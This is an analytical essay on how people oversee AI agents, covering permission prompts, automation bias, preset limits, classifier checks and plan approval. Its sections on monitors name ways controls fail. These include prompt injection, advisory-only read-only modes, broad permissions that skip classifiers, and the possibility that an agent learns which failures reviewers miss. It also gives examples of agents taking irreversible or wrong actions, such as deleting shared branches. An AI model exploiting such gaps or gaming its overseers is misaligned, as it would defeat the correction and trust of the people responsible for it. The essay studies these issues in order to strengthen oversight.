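Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can sidestep such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to overrule the software, which protects people only if officials overrule it for good reasons. The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight. They suggest that the reviewer should be able to understand the tool, disagree with it and weigh other information, but Green points out that none sets a standard for meaningful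 oversight. One of the seven is the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act. Under Article 14 of the final law, overseers should stay alert to automation bias.

Green objects first that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, and second that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe. Officials who would hesitate to let such an algorithm decide on its own may adopt it if a person has the final say, even if that person corrects few of its errors.

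Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court knew of concerns about the tool's errors and biases but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to consult a score that must not change any.

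Green wants institutions to carry the burden of proof instead. Before adopting an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify its use in writing. Some uses would be banned, including facial recognition by police, whatever its accuracy. For others, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. It would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the tool, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then review the justification. Green's model for this review is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring the tool's use, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

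The demand for evidence is the strongest part of this proposal. Green found no policy that required testing people and algorithms together before deployment, although such tests are feasible. A bank could give loan officers past applications, some with estimates it knows to be wrong, and count how many of the errors they catch. Agents are harder to test this way because their tasks vary and providers often replace the underlying model, so a result may not hold a few months later.

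The proposal also doesn't require agencies to test unaided human decisions, which they fall back on if the algorithm fails its test. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, so this fallback could sometimes keep the worse decision-maker in place. Testing the existing human process alongside the new one would show whether that is the case.

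### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Oversight policies also affect who takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The chief called the investigation sloppy, though he had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

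*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system.

Elish's fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. A backup supply could not reach the reactor because staff had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room indicated this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full,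 and they concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that this explanation leaves out the designers who gave them misleading displays. It also leaves out the managers who had ignored the clogging for weeks and told workers to cut corners on valve tests.

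Crootof and colleagues describe a similar reaction to the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the US regulator about it, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information. Boeing had considered and rejected a cockpit light that would have warned of one kind of failure in the system.

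A loan officer could be in the same position after approving a payment that the agent had based on the wrong customer's payslips. The log would contain the officer's name and the time of approval, which would make the officer easier to blame than the engineer who decided what the permission prompt would show. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes shifting liability from people in the loop to people outside it. It observes that contracts limiting liability already distance the makers of AI products from the harm those products cause. Shifting liability would give providers a reason to build better review screens, but the officer would need to keep some responsibility or would have less reason to read them.

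### Choosing the reviewer's role

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers keep making this mistake because they reason from lists of what people do better and what machines do better. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", from the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". A lawmaker who worries that an algorithm lacks judgement adds a person to supply it and expects the pair to have the strengths of both. But the combination can have weaknesses that neither has alone. The person now has to stay alert for long periods, or notice what information the software failed to take into account, and may do these things badly.

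A redesign therefore has to start by defining the reviewer's role. Even correcting mistakes involves several jobs. One is to catch factual errors, and another is to adjust advice that is sound in general but wrong for the particular case. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that rates a medical treatment as low-risk on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion would disregard that rating. A third job is to correct bias when the software accurately reflects an unjust pattern in its data.

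These jobs call for different support. The doctor needs information about the patient that the software does not have. Someone responsible for stopping the system in an emergency needs practice in doing so. Someone who corrects bias needs to see many cases side by side, because one refused loan is little evidence of a pattern. If a company keeps a person only to preserve a job, better displays are irrelevant. Crootof and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate the whole combination of people, software and organisation, and they look to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices for models.

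### How agents may wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to agents. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task get less practice at doing it, looking for evidence and considering alternatives, which are the skills they need to review it. Newcomers may never acquire these skills. An officer who joins the bank after it adopts the agent might never have compared a payslip with a bank statement by hand, and so would have little basis for doubting the agent's comparison. Experts are also at risk, particularly just outside their specialism, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

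As people become less engaged, they turn to shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. People also tend to agree with an answer they see before forming their own view (anchoring). Approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many permission prompts, adds to these effects.

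Poor review could also make the agent worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If a tired officer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it, and the developer trains the agent on that approval, the agent will tend to produce more summaries like it. Later officers will then find even less to question. An agent might also learn which failures overseers rarely notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not document a case of it.

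The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they call it initial evidence, and writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. Some of the first-hand accounts they cite come from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. A direct test would measure how many bad actions overseers stop in their first week with an agent and again a year later.

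One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. This difference shows that adaptation will be harder, but not that it will fail. Still, experience could make oversight worse if agents rarely err because, according to Bainbridge, operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

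### What developers and deployers could change

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at well-chosen points. An officer might have to record a provisional decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record for audits. Before an important payment, the screen could prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind the approval. The software could also present several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

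Other changes would help officers regain awareness of what the agent is doing. The agent could finish a set of related actions and then show all the changes together, so that the officer can judge them side by side. In the bank, one screen might show the old and new income figures, the documents behind them and the payment that depends on them. Software would check whatever needs no judgement, and the bank would define in advance which actions need approval, so that officers can save their attention for the decisions that need it.

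Deployers would be responsible for supporting the reviewers. Officers would regularly process some loans without AI, and they would learn what kinds of error to expect and how to notice when their attention is slipping. The bank would enforce breaks, rotate officers between tasks and split long runs into shifts. It would choose overseers who know the work and gain nothing from an approval. It would also drop targets that reward volume, like the one at the software company whose technology chief wanted engineers to merge twice as many changes.

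Both groups could measure how well review works. Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A deployer can also plant known errors, called canaries, and count how many the reviewer catches.

### Whether redesign can keep up with agents

Most of the friction-based remedies make each review slower. In the earlier illustration, a bank's 50 agents sent 100 requests an hour to people who spent two minutes on each, so the bank needed 3.3 reviewers. Suppose that recording a provisional decision adds one minute to each review. The bank now needs five reviewers. A ten-minute break every hour raises that to six, and if each reviewer also spends one day in five processing loans without AI, the bank needs 7.5. With all these remedies in place, cutting the requests that need approval from 100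 an hour to 40 would reduce the number of reviewers to three.

So the redesign is feasible if it greatly reduces the number of approvals. The friction may help reviewers catch a larger share of bad requests among those that remain, but the bank has to rely on limits and automated checks for actions that no longer reach a person. Mitchell and colleagues include both in their list, so they may be closer to people who want fewer approvals than their criticism of current practice suggests.

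Friction can also become routine. A reviewer who types the same sentence into the "what assumption?" box forty times a day is much like Bainbridge's operators, who could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. For Bainbridge, an irony is a solution that enlarges the problem it should reduce. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies this idea to the remedies of human factors engineering itself, including training, procedures and design. Its argument is a reason to test each remedy before adding it to the reviewer's workload.

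Canaries are one way to run such tests, but useful results take time. If one request in 50 is a planted error, a reviewer who makes 240 decisions a day sees about five of them. Someone who catches 80 percent will miss one on an average day, so a single miss is little evidence of poor review. After 20 working days and roughly 100 canaries, the bank could estimate the catch rate to within about eight percentage points. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. If only one real request in 100 is bad, a reviewer would see about two planted errors for every real one. Some distrust might be healthy, but if the reviewer redoes all the agent's work, the bank has no reason to use the agent. The bank must also ensure that an approved canary never leads to a real payment.

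The redesign burdens the provider, the bank and its officers, but much of the benefit goes to applicants, who will rarely learn that an officer caught a mistake in their file. The provider has to build a slower product, and early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. The bank pays for more of its officers' time. The officers accept closer monitoring, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could reuse to judge performance. A bank that expects its competitors to skip the added friction has a commercial reason to skip it too.

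Most of the remedies also come from research on other kinds of system. In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues report no trial in which overseers of agents stopped more bad actions with one of the remedies than without it. The table shows where some of the ideas come from.

| Remedy | Origin of the idea or evidence |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the recommendation | Experiments with people who used algorithmic advice, some of which found improvement |
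| Questions that prompt reflection | Research on people who searched for information with generative AI |
| Tracking how overrides change with fatigue | A study of repeated alerts in software that supports clinical decisions |
| Rotating people between tasks | Research from the 1990s on monitoring automated systems |
| Regular work without the machine | Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift |
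| Checking whether reviewers ask for more evidence as the stakes rise | A new proposal by Mitchell and colleagues |

Some of these measures should carry over to agents better than others. People tire and lose skill whatever the software does, so breaks and practice have a good chance of helping. Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the system's output is harder to transfer. A loan officer can estimate the risk of default before seeing a score, but a reviewer cannot easily write down in advance what an agent should do at its ninth step when that depends on what it finds at the eighth. Bainbridge proposed simulators where hands-on practice was impractical, but cautioned that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies for diagnosing problems. Such training is expensive, and operators of the most reliable systems may need the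 most of it because they get the least practice on the job.

Redesigning review does not make people faster. Bainbridge accepted that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a rate that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. A bank could slow its agent this way for large loans. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. If no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the system.

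## The view that preset limits and automated checks should replace most approvals

Supporters of preset limits apply Bainbridge's point about very fast failures to most of what an agent does. They think people should decide in advance what an agent may do, and software should enforce those decisions on every tool call. A person would approve only the few actions flagged by the limits.

An officer who sets a payment ceiling before the agent starts has time to think and consult colleagues, unlike one who is answering the two-hundredth permission prompt of the day. Software also applies a rule the same way on the thousandth call as on the first. The view depends on whether people can describe most harmful actions in advance and whether an automated check can recognise most of the rest.

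Supporters of this view differ on how many approvals should remain. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) report in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* that the industry has converged on enforcing rules outside the model, at the moment an agent acts. IMDA also prefers hard limits, but wants to keep human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions.

### The layers of control

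The simplest limit is not to give an agent the task. IMDA advises organisations to weigh how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. The risk is higher, for example, if the agent reads web pages that an attacker could have written. IMDA also points out that ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better. In an account included in IMDA's framework, the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. MSD is building software to enforce its policies at runtime before it permits the highest levels.

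Once an organisation has chosen a task, it can apply the principle of least privilege and give the agent access only to the data and tools the task requires. IMDA adds that permissions should expire, and that people should not be able to give an agent access they lack themselves. A bank could give its loan agent credentials that open only one customer's file, and only during one application. If the bank had tied the credentials to the right person, the agent could no longer fetch the payslips of another customer with the same name.

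An isolated environment, or sandbox, limits the damage an agent can do by restricting what its actions can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the Claude Code documentation, distinguishes this from the permission mode, which determines whether the agent asks before it acts. If a sandbox contains only copies of the bank's files, a command that deletes everything destroys only the copies.

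A cap on each payment does not limit total spending. An agent limited to 5,000 per payment could still send 100 payments of 4,900 in an hour, for a total of 490,000. The bank therefore also needs a cap on the total, or a rate limit, which restricts how often the agent can use a tool.

Fixed rules usually permit or forbid an action, but AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent may install software only if it also notifies the head of information security. Other rules waive a duty or settle conflicts between rules. A company might forbid the export of regulated data but make an exception for an agent with a credential from its compliance authority. A rule can also cover a whole category, so a ban on reading protected health information extends to children's cancer records once someone classifies them as health information.

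AgenticRei reduces each request to the actor, the action and what the action would affect. It then looks up the relevant rules, and the language model plays no part in the decision. The lookup took under 10 milliseconds in early measurements. Joshi and colleagues have so far only simulated credential verification, and are still working on connecting the prototype to production systems.

IMDA thinks a check by another model can work best for risks that are too varied for fixed rules. For example, a developer using Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, might approve a type of command that fetches documentation, and the agent might later append a second command that writes an unexpected file. A rule that matched only the beginning of the command would allow both. CodeBuddy's monitoring can require fresh approval in such cases.

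Alerts notify a person when, for example, an agent repeatedly fails to use a tool or tries to open something off limits. An alert does not stop an action by itself, so it helps most with patterns that develop gradually and with mistakes that someone can still correct.

The last layer is refusal by default. IMDA recommends it when supervisors are unreachable or no policy covers a new kind of action. AgenticRei also refuses an action after an error, a timeout or a missing rule, because otherwise a crash could switch off the controls. The drawback is that a legitimate loan may have to wait until morning.

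Together, these layers can greatly reduce the number of approvals. In the earlier illustration, a bank's agents made 1,000 tool calls an hour and sent 100 of them to people. Suppose fixed rules settle 850 calls and an automated check handles the other 150, passing ten to a person. At two minutes each, reviewing those ten takes 20 minutes an hour, so the bank needs a third of a reviewer instead of 3.3.

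### Why an enforced rule is stronger than an instruction

An instruction to a model is text in its prompt, alongside everything else the agent has read. The model's output depends on all of that text, which may include a document that an attacker wrote to redirect the agent (an attack called prompt injection). Joshi and colleagues warn that even without an attacker, a model that has been told the rules may not follow them. They cite the developers of A2AS, a security framework that relies partly on the model's own reasoning. The developers acknowledge that variations in this reasoning can lead to misinterpretation or partial compliance.

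An enforced rule takes effect after the model has produced its request. If the loan agent's credentials do not give it access to other customers' files, a request for those files fails, whatever text led to it. The rule is also the same for every user, whereas IMDA observes that safeguards written into prompts tend to differ from user to user.

Enforcement works only if the rule covers every route to the forbidden result. If a bank removes an agent's email tool but lets it run any program, the agent can still use a program to send email. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this mode suspends broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, for the same reason. A user may have granted such a permission for convenience, but it would let the most damaging commands skip the automated check.

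### A payroll agent with limits set before each run

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that provides privacy infrastructure, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. According to the company's description in IMDA's framework, the agent calculates salaries and mandatory contributions, checks expense claims and account details, and pays the staff.

Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential. It specifies which employee records the agent can use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum bank transfer, which the director sets at the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, then blocks and records any that it doesn't allow. Salaries, identity numbers and bank details also stay inside that hardware. The agent receives reference codes instead, so a malicious document cannot make it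 reveal a salary.

Suppose base salaries come to 200,000 and the margin is 5 percent, which makes the ceiling 210,000. Suppose also that the company owes 6,000 in expenses in an ordinary month.

| What happens | Transfer requested | Effect of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calculates everything correctly | 206,000 | The payment goes out |
| The agent counts some salaries twice, adding 30,000 | 236,000 | The system blocks an incorrect payment |
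| The agent pays a 3,000 expense claim twice | 209,000 | An incorrect payment goes out |
| Staff are due 15,000 in bonuses that the director forgot when setting the ceiling | 221,000 | The system blocks a correct payment |
| The director enters a wrong contribution rate, adding 2,000 | 208,000 | A payment goes out with errors throughout |

In an ordinary month, the ceiling limits the total overpayment to 4,000. It does not prevent smaller errors, or errors that cancel out, such as paying one employee too much and another too little. A narrower margin would catch more mistakes but also block more correct payrolls.

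Payroll suits preset limits and automated checks unusually well because the steps repeat every month and the company knows roughly what the total should be. Terminal 3 describes how its controls work but does not report how many errors they have stopped. It also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells secure data processing.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Programming is less predictable than payroll, so fixed limits cover less of it and leave more to an automated check. Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands. Anthropic then introduced auto mode as a research preview (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

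Claude Code can read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, without an automated check. The user can review the edits later. A classifier, which is a second model, allows or blocks most other actions, including running shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), making web requests, using outside tools and launching subagents.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because files and web pages may contain hostile instructions. Separate software scans those results before they reach the agent and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to manipulate the agent.

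The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same material more carefully, which clears most of the false alarms. It compares the action with more than 20 block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and finally with what the user asked for. The block rules cover four kinds of action:

- destroying data or sending it outside
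- weakening security, such as by turning off logging
- trusting unknown code or services, or searching for passwords
- bypassing review or interfering with other people's work

By default, Anthropic treats only the working folder and the project's linked online repositories as trusted. A company has to add its other systems to the trusted list before the agent can send anything to them.

The user's request can matter as much as the agent's command. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another example, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the closest matching name, which might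 have belonged to someone else.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or shuts down if it is running where no one can answer. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do so must leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

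### What a person must decide in anticipatory oversight

Caps and block rules mostly specify what an agent may not do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in a philosophical paper, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, that a person who sets limits in advance has to decide much more than that. They imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent declines each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a full calendar, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. The research leader has a duty to supervise her students and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved every message, and reviewing only the overall pattern would reveal the problem after it had affected the students.

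Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda would list the agent's purposes in order of priority and set limits on what the agent may do and which data it may use. It would also list considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as her duty to students and the confidentiality of unpublished work. It would specify when the agent must hand a decision back to her, for instance when the agent is very uncertain or its decisions start to drift.

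She does not have to foresee every case. Baum and colleagues think no complete set of rules is possible, because the same fact can be a reason to act in one situation and a reason not to in another. She might normally want the agent to refuse unsolicited requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. So she states what she can and marks what she has not settled. She also decides which duty comes first when two conflict, such as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to a funder. After each run, she reads the record and revises the agenda.

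Baum and colleagues count this as human oversight because she still influences the agent's behaviour while it is in use, through the conditions under which it acts. Their test comes from an older theory of meaningful human control, in which a system "tracks" a reason only if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different. If the research leader adds her duty to students to the agenda and the refusals continue, she does not control that part of the agent's behaviour on this test, however good her document is.

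They also draw on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Anticipatory oversight shifts much of that work from monitoring to planning, teaching and learning.

The philosophical paper cites *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the consensus paper from a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, for support. As quoted there, the consensus paper accepts that real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems "may be infeasible" and identifies guardrails set before deployment as a research frontier. This is a reason to study anticipatory oversight, but not evidence that it works. The two papers' agreement is not independent, because three of the four people who wrote the philosophical paper also worked on the consensus paper. The consensus paper also defines oversight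 as requiring people to monitor the system and intervene, so limits that nobody revisits would not qualify.

Baum and colleagues therefore only partly support replacing most approvals. They want anticipatory oversight to complement intervention during a run, and they reject closed lists of rules that omit the reasons behind them. They also say that current agents do not seem to meet their conditions and that organisations should postpone high-risk deployments until agents do.

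### Objections and replies

People cannot write limits for situations that nobody has imagined. Refusal by default stops unfamiliar actions, but it does not stop familiar actions with unexpected effects, such as the refusals to students or the duplicate expense claim. Supporters reply that organisations can introduce agents gradually and revise the limits as they learn. But revision can also weaken limits. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that relaxed confirmation requirements and raised thresholds in small steps. Nobody decided on the overall change, but the firms ended up governing powerful systems as if they were still cautious pilots. A bank could reduce this risk by giving every raised limit a named approver and an expiry date.

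The automated check may make the same mistakes as the agent. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode was itself a Claude model when Anthropic described the design. As a hypothetical example, suppose a check catches 90 of 100 harmful actions in one set. In a second set of 100, 30 come from a misunderstanding that the check shares, and it catches only ten of those. If it still catches 90 percent of the other 70, it misses 27 in total. A catch rate measured on one set of actions may therefore not hold for another. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one source of shared error but not errors that come from similar training. A deployer could choose a check from a different provider, and fixed limits on access and spending still apply when the check fails.

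Supporters add that human reviewers make mistakes too. In Anthropic's own comparison with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode stopped many more dangerous commands than the testers did.

Another objection is that the vendor is judging its own product. Anthropic makes both the agent and the check, wrote the default block rules, and ran or arranged the main tests. It also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic never had access to, so Anthropic could not tune the classifier to the test. But Anthropic still chose the testers and published the results. A bank with enough expertise could add its own block rules, attempt harmful commands in a test environment and count how many get through,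 but a small company is more likely to have to trust the defaults.

Preset limits also move responsibility to whoever set them. If Terminal 3's payroll used a wrong contribution rate, the human resources director would be responsible. That seems fairer than blaming an officer who answers 240 prompts a day, because the director had time to check the rate and the power to change it. Baum and colleagues go further and argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. In their view, she owes an explanation but deserves blame only if she can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse. If the software failed to enforce a sound agenda, the provider must answer too, and each can be fully answerable for the same harm. They leave open who should pay compensation.

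Preset limits could move Elish's moral crumple zone from the person who approves actions to the person who sets the limits. A director might have to follow a policy she did not write, or have no time to read the agent's records. Baum and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and warn that agendas and inspections can become empty formalities. Their account of responsibility also covers only a single person who supervises one or more agents, not an institution or several people who share the job. It therefore excludes the typical bank, where one team owns the model, another runs the infrastructure and a third writes the policy. Joshi and colleagues report that, under such arrangements, no team may be able to reconstruct who authorised an action. AgenticRei records which version of the rules applied to each decision, but the bank would also have to record who approved that version and why.

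## The view that people should approve an agent's plan before it acts

In plan approval, an agent drafts the steps it proposes to take, and a person reviews, edits and accepts them before the agent carries them out. This adds a decision about the particular task to the preset limits that cover every run. The person who sets those limits cannot consider the details of any one run. A director, for example, can cap a payroll transfer without knowing which expense claims it will include.

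Supporters see plan approval as a way to keep human judgement without making people answer repeated permission prompts. Whether it works depends on what the plan contains and whether anything makes the agent follow it after approval.

### One decision for a whole task

Anthropic says it added plan mode to Claude Code because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests when a task takes dozens of actions. In plan mode, users can see and edit the intended actions before the run starts, and can still intervene during it. According to Anthropic, this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where it finds users most want to exercise judgement.

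Reviewing a plan can take much less time than reviewing individual tool calls. In the earlier illustration, a bank sent one tool call in ten to a person, who spent two minutes on each. A task with 40 calls would therefore need four reviews, or eight minutes. If an officer can review the plan in four minutes, the bank needs 1.7 reviewers instead of 3.3. Alternatively, it could keep the same staff and spend eight minutes on each plan.

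A plan also lets the officer see how steps combine. If the loan agent that revealed an applicant's second job had first drafted a plan from her file, the plan could have shown that job right next to the email to her main employer.

The review also happens before the agent can do any harm. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) note in *Magentic-UI* that an agent's run can last from a few minutes to several hours, so clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand is much easier than correcting the result.

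Finally, a person can improve a plan as well as refuse it. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent proposes to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, so they change that step. A yes-or-no prompt would have let them reject the purchase but not change where the agent looked.

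*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* lists planning with the agent as one of four forms of oversight that developers already perform. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) found that developers concentrate their effort at the planning stage.

### From request to action

Products differ in the details, but a full procedure has six steps:

1. The agent investigates with read-only access. It can open files and search records but cannot change them.
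2. It states how it understands the task and asks about anything unclear.
3. It proposes a list of steps.
4. The person edits the steps, asks for another version, or accepts them. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that organisations can also require a written justification.
5. The agent carries out the accepted steps.
6. If the steps need to change, the agent pauses while the person reviews the change.

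Read-only access during planning matters because an agent that can make changes may do so before anyone has approved the plan. GitHub gives its plan agent read-only tools for research. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a planning mode for database work in which the agent can query data but not change it.

Software does not always enforce this restriction. For *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) inspected Claude Code and found that plan mode then relied mainly on text reminding the model not to make changes, while the editing tools remained available. According to Anthropic's 2026 documentation, Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has allowed permission checks to be bypassed. xAI says its coding agent similarly rejects edits to anything but the plan file until the plan is approved.

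The agent also must not be able to end the planning stage by itself. Under a design note from the software project Grida, an agent can propose switching from planning to writing but cannot make the switch. Otherwise, according to the note, the "read-only" limit on planning would be only advisory.

Even an enforced read-only stage carries some risk. A web search sends the search terms to an outside service, so an agent that looks up an applicant by name discloses that name before anyone approves the plan. The agent may also read a document that contains hostile instructions and put them into the plan. The reviewer can notice them only if the plan is detailed enough to reveal them.

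### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It adapts Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, and treats the user as a member of the team. If the request is unclear, a lead agent called the Orchestrator first asks a question. It then drafts a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it.

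The plan for making a spreadsheet of the latest papers on computer-use agents had two steps. A web-browsing agent would search for the papers and collect their details, and a coding agent would then create a file listing titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links. The user can edit such a plan directly, comment on it, or ask for a new one, and no step runs until the user accepts the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues wrote the plans in ordinary language so that users could understand and edit them. A plan written as a computer program could describe more complicated procedures, but fewer people could read it. Plans in ordinary language are also harder to enforce, because software cannot easily test whether a click on a web page counts as "gather the details of the papers".

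During the run, the Orchestrator repeatedly assesses its progress. If it judges that the plan no longer works, it drafts another and submits it to the user for approval. A model therefore decides which changes are large enough to need the user's approval.

Magentic-UI also has safeguards that don't depend on the plan. If the user has set a list of permitted websites, the browsing agent needs approval to visit any other site. The system also sorts actions by whether they are reversible. Some actions, such as uploading a file, always require approval, while others, such as scrolling, never do. Because clicking a button can have many different effects, another model determines whether a click needs approval. These safeguards can catch a dangerous step in an approved plan, or one that the plan never mentioned.

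### Plan modes in coding agents

Plan modes in commercial coding agents follow much the same pattern. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor, the agent presents a plan that lists the affected files and the tests it will run. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* tells users to check whether the plan solves the right problem, fits the existing project, states its assumptions and includes a convincing test of the result. The software disables the approval button while the user has unsubmitted feedback.

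The same click that approves a plan can also loosen the controls on how the agent carries it out. In Claude Code, the user can accept the plan and review each edit individually, or accept it and let the agent continue in auto mode. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, choosing to let the agent continue automatically turns off further permission prompts. Microsoft warns users that approving a plan and approving tool actions are separate decisions, and advises them to review the session's permissions before the work starts.

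Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for another coding tool, recommends that users who get the wrong result undo the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again. This is good advice for code because developers usually keep earlier versions. A company that has paid the wrong supplier cannot start again in this way. Plan approval developed largely in coding products, where the effects of a poor plan are often easy to undo, so its popularity there is weak evidence that it would work well for payments.

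### How firmly a plan binds the agent

An approved plan can affect an agent to three different degrees:

| Type of plan | What the plan does | What happens if the agent departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Lets a person see what the agent is likely to do | The action goes ahead, and someone may notice later |
| Instructed | Forms part of the text that the model receives, with an instruction to follow it | The action goes ahead unless another safeguard blocks it |
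| Enforced | Supplies the terms that software checks before each tool call | The software blocks the action |

IMDA suggests logging an agent's plan for a user to check, which makes it an informative plan. Magentic-UI uses instructed plans, with separate safeguards for some actions. Claude Code's plans are also best understood as instructed. When Ronacher looked, the plan was a text file that the agent read back before starting work. Anthropic now says that approving a plan changes the permission mode, and does not describe any check of later actions against the plan.

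As with preset limits, only enforcement can rule out a departure from the approved plan, because the check runs outside the model and does not depend on what the model has read.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that can enforce a plan. The system first tries to verify the plan against formal rules, called specifications. This may not settle whether the plan follows every rule, and the agent may depart from the plan, so the system also checks each tool call during the run. It tests whether the call's inputs meet the tool's requirements, and it blocks the call if adding it to the sequence of earlier calls would break a rule. For example, a rule could require a delivery check before every payment.

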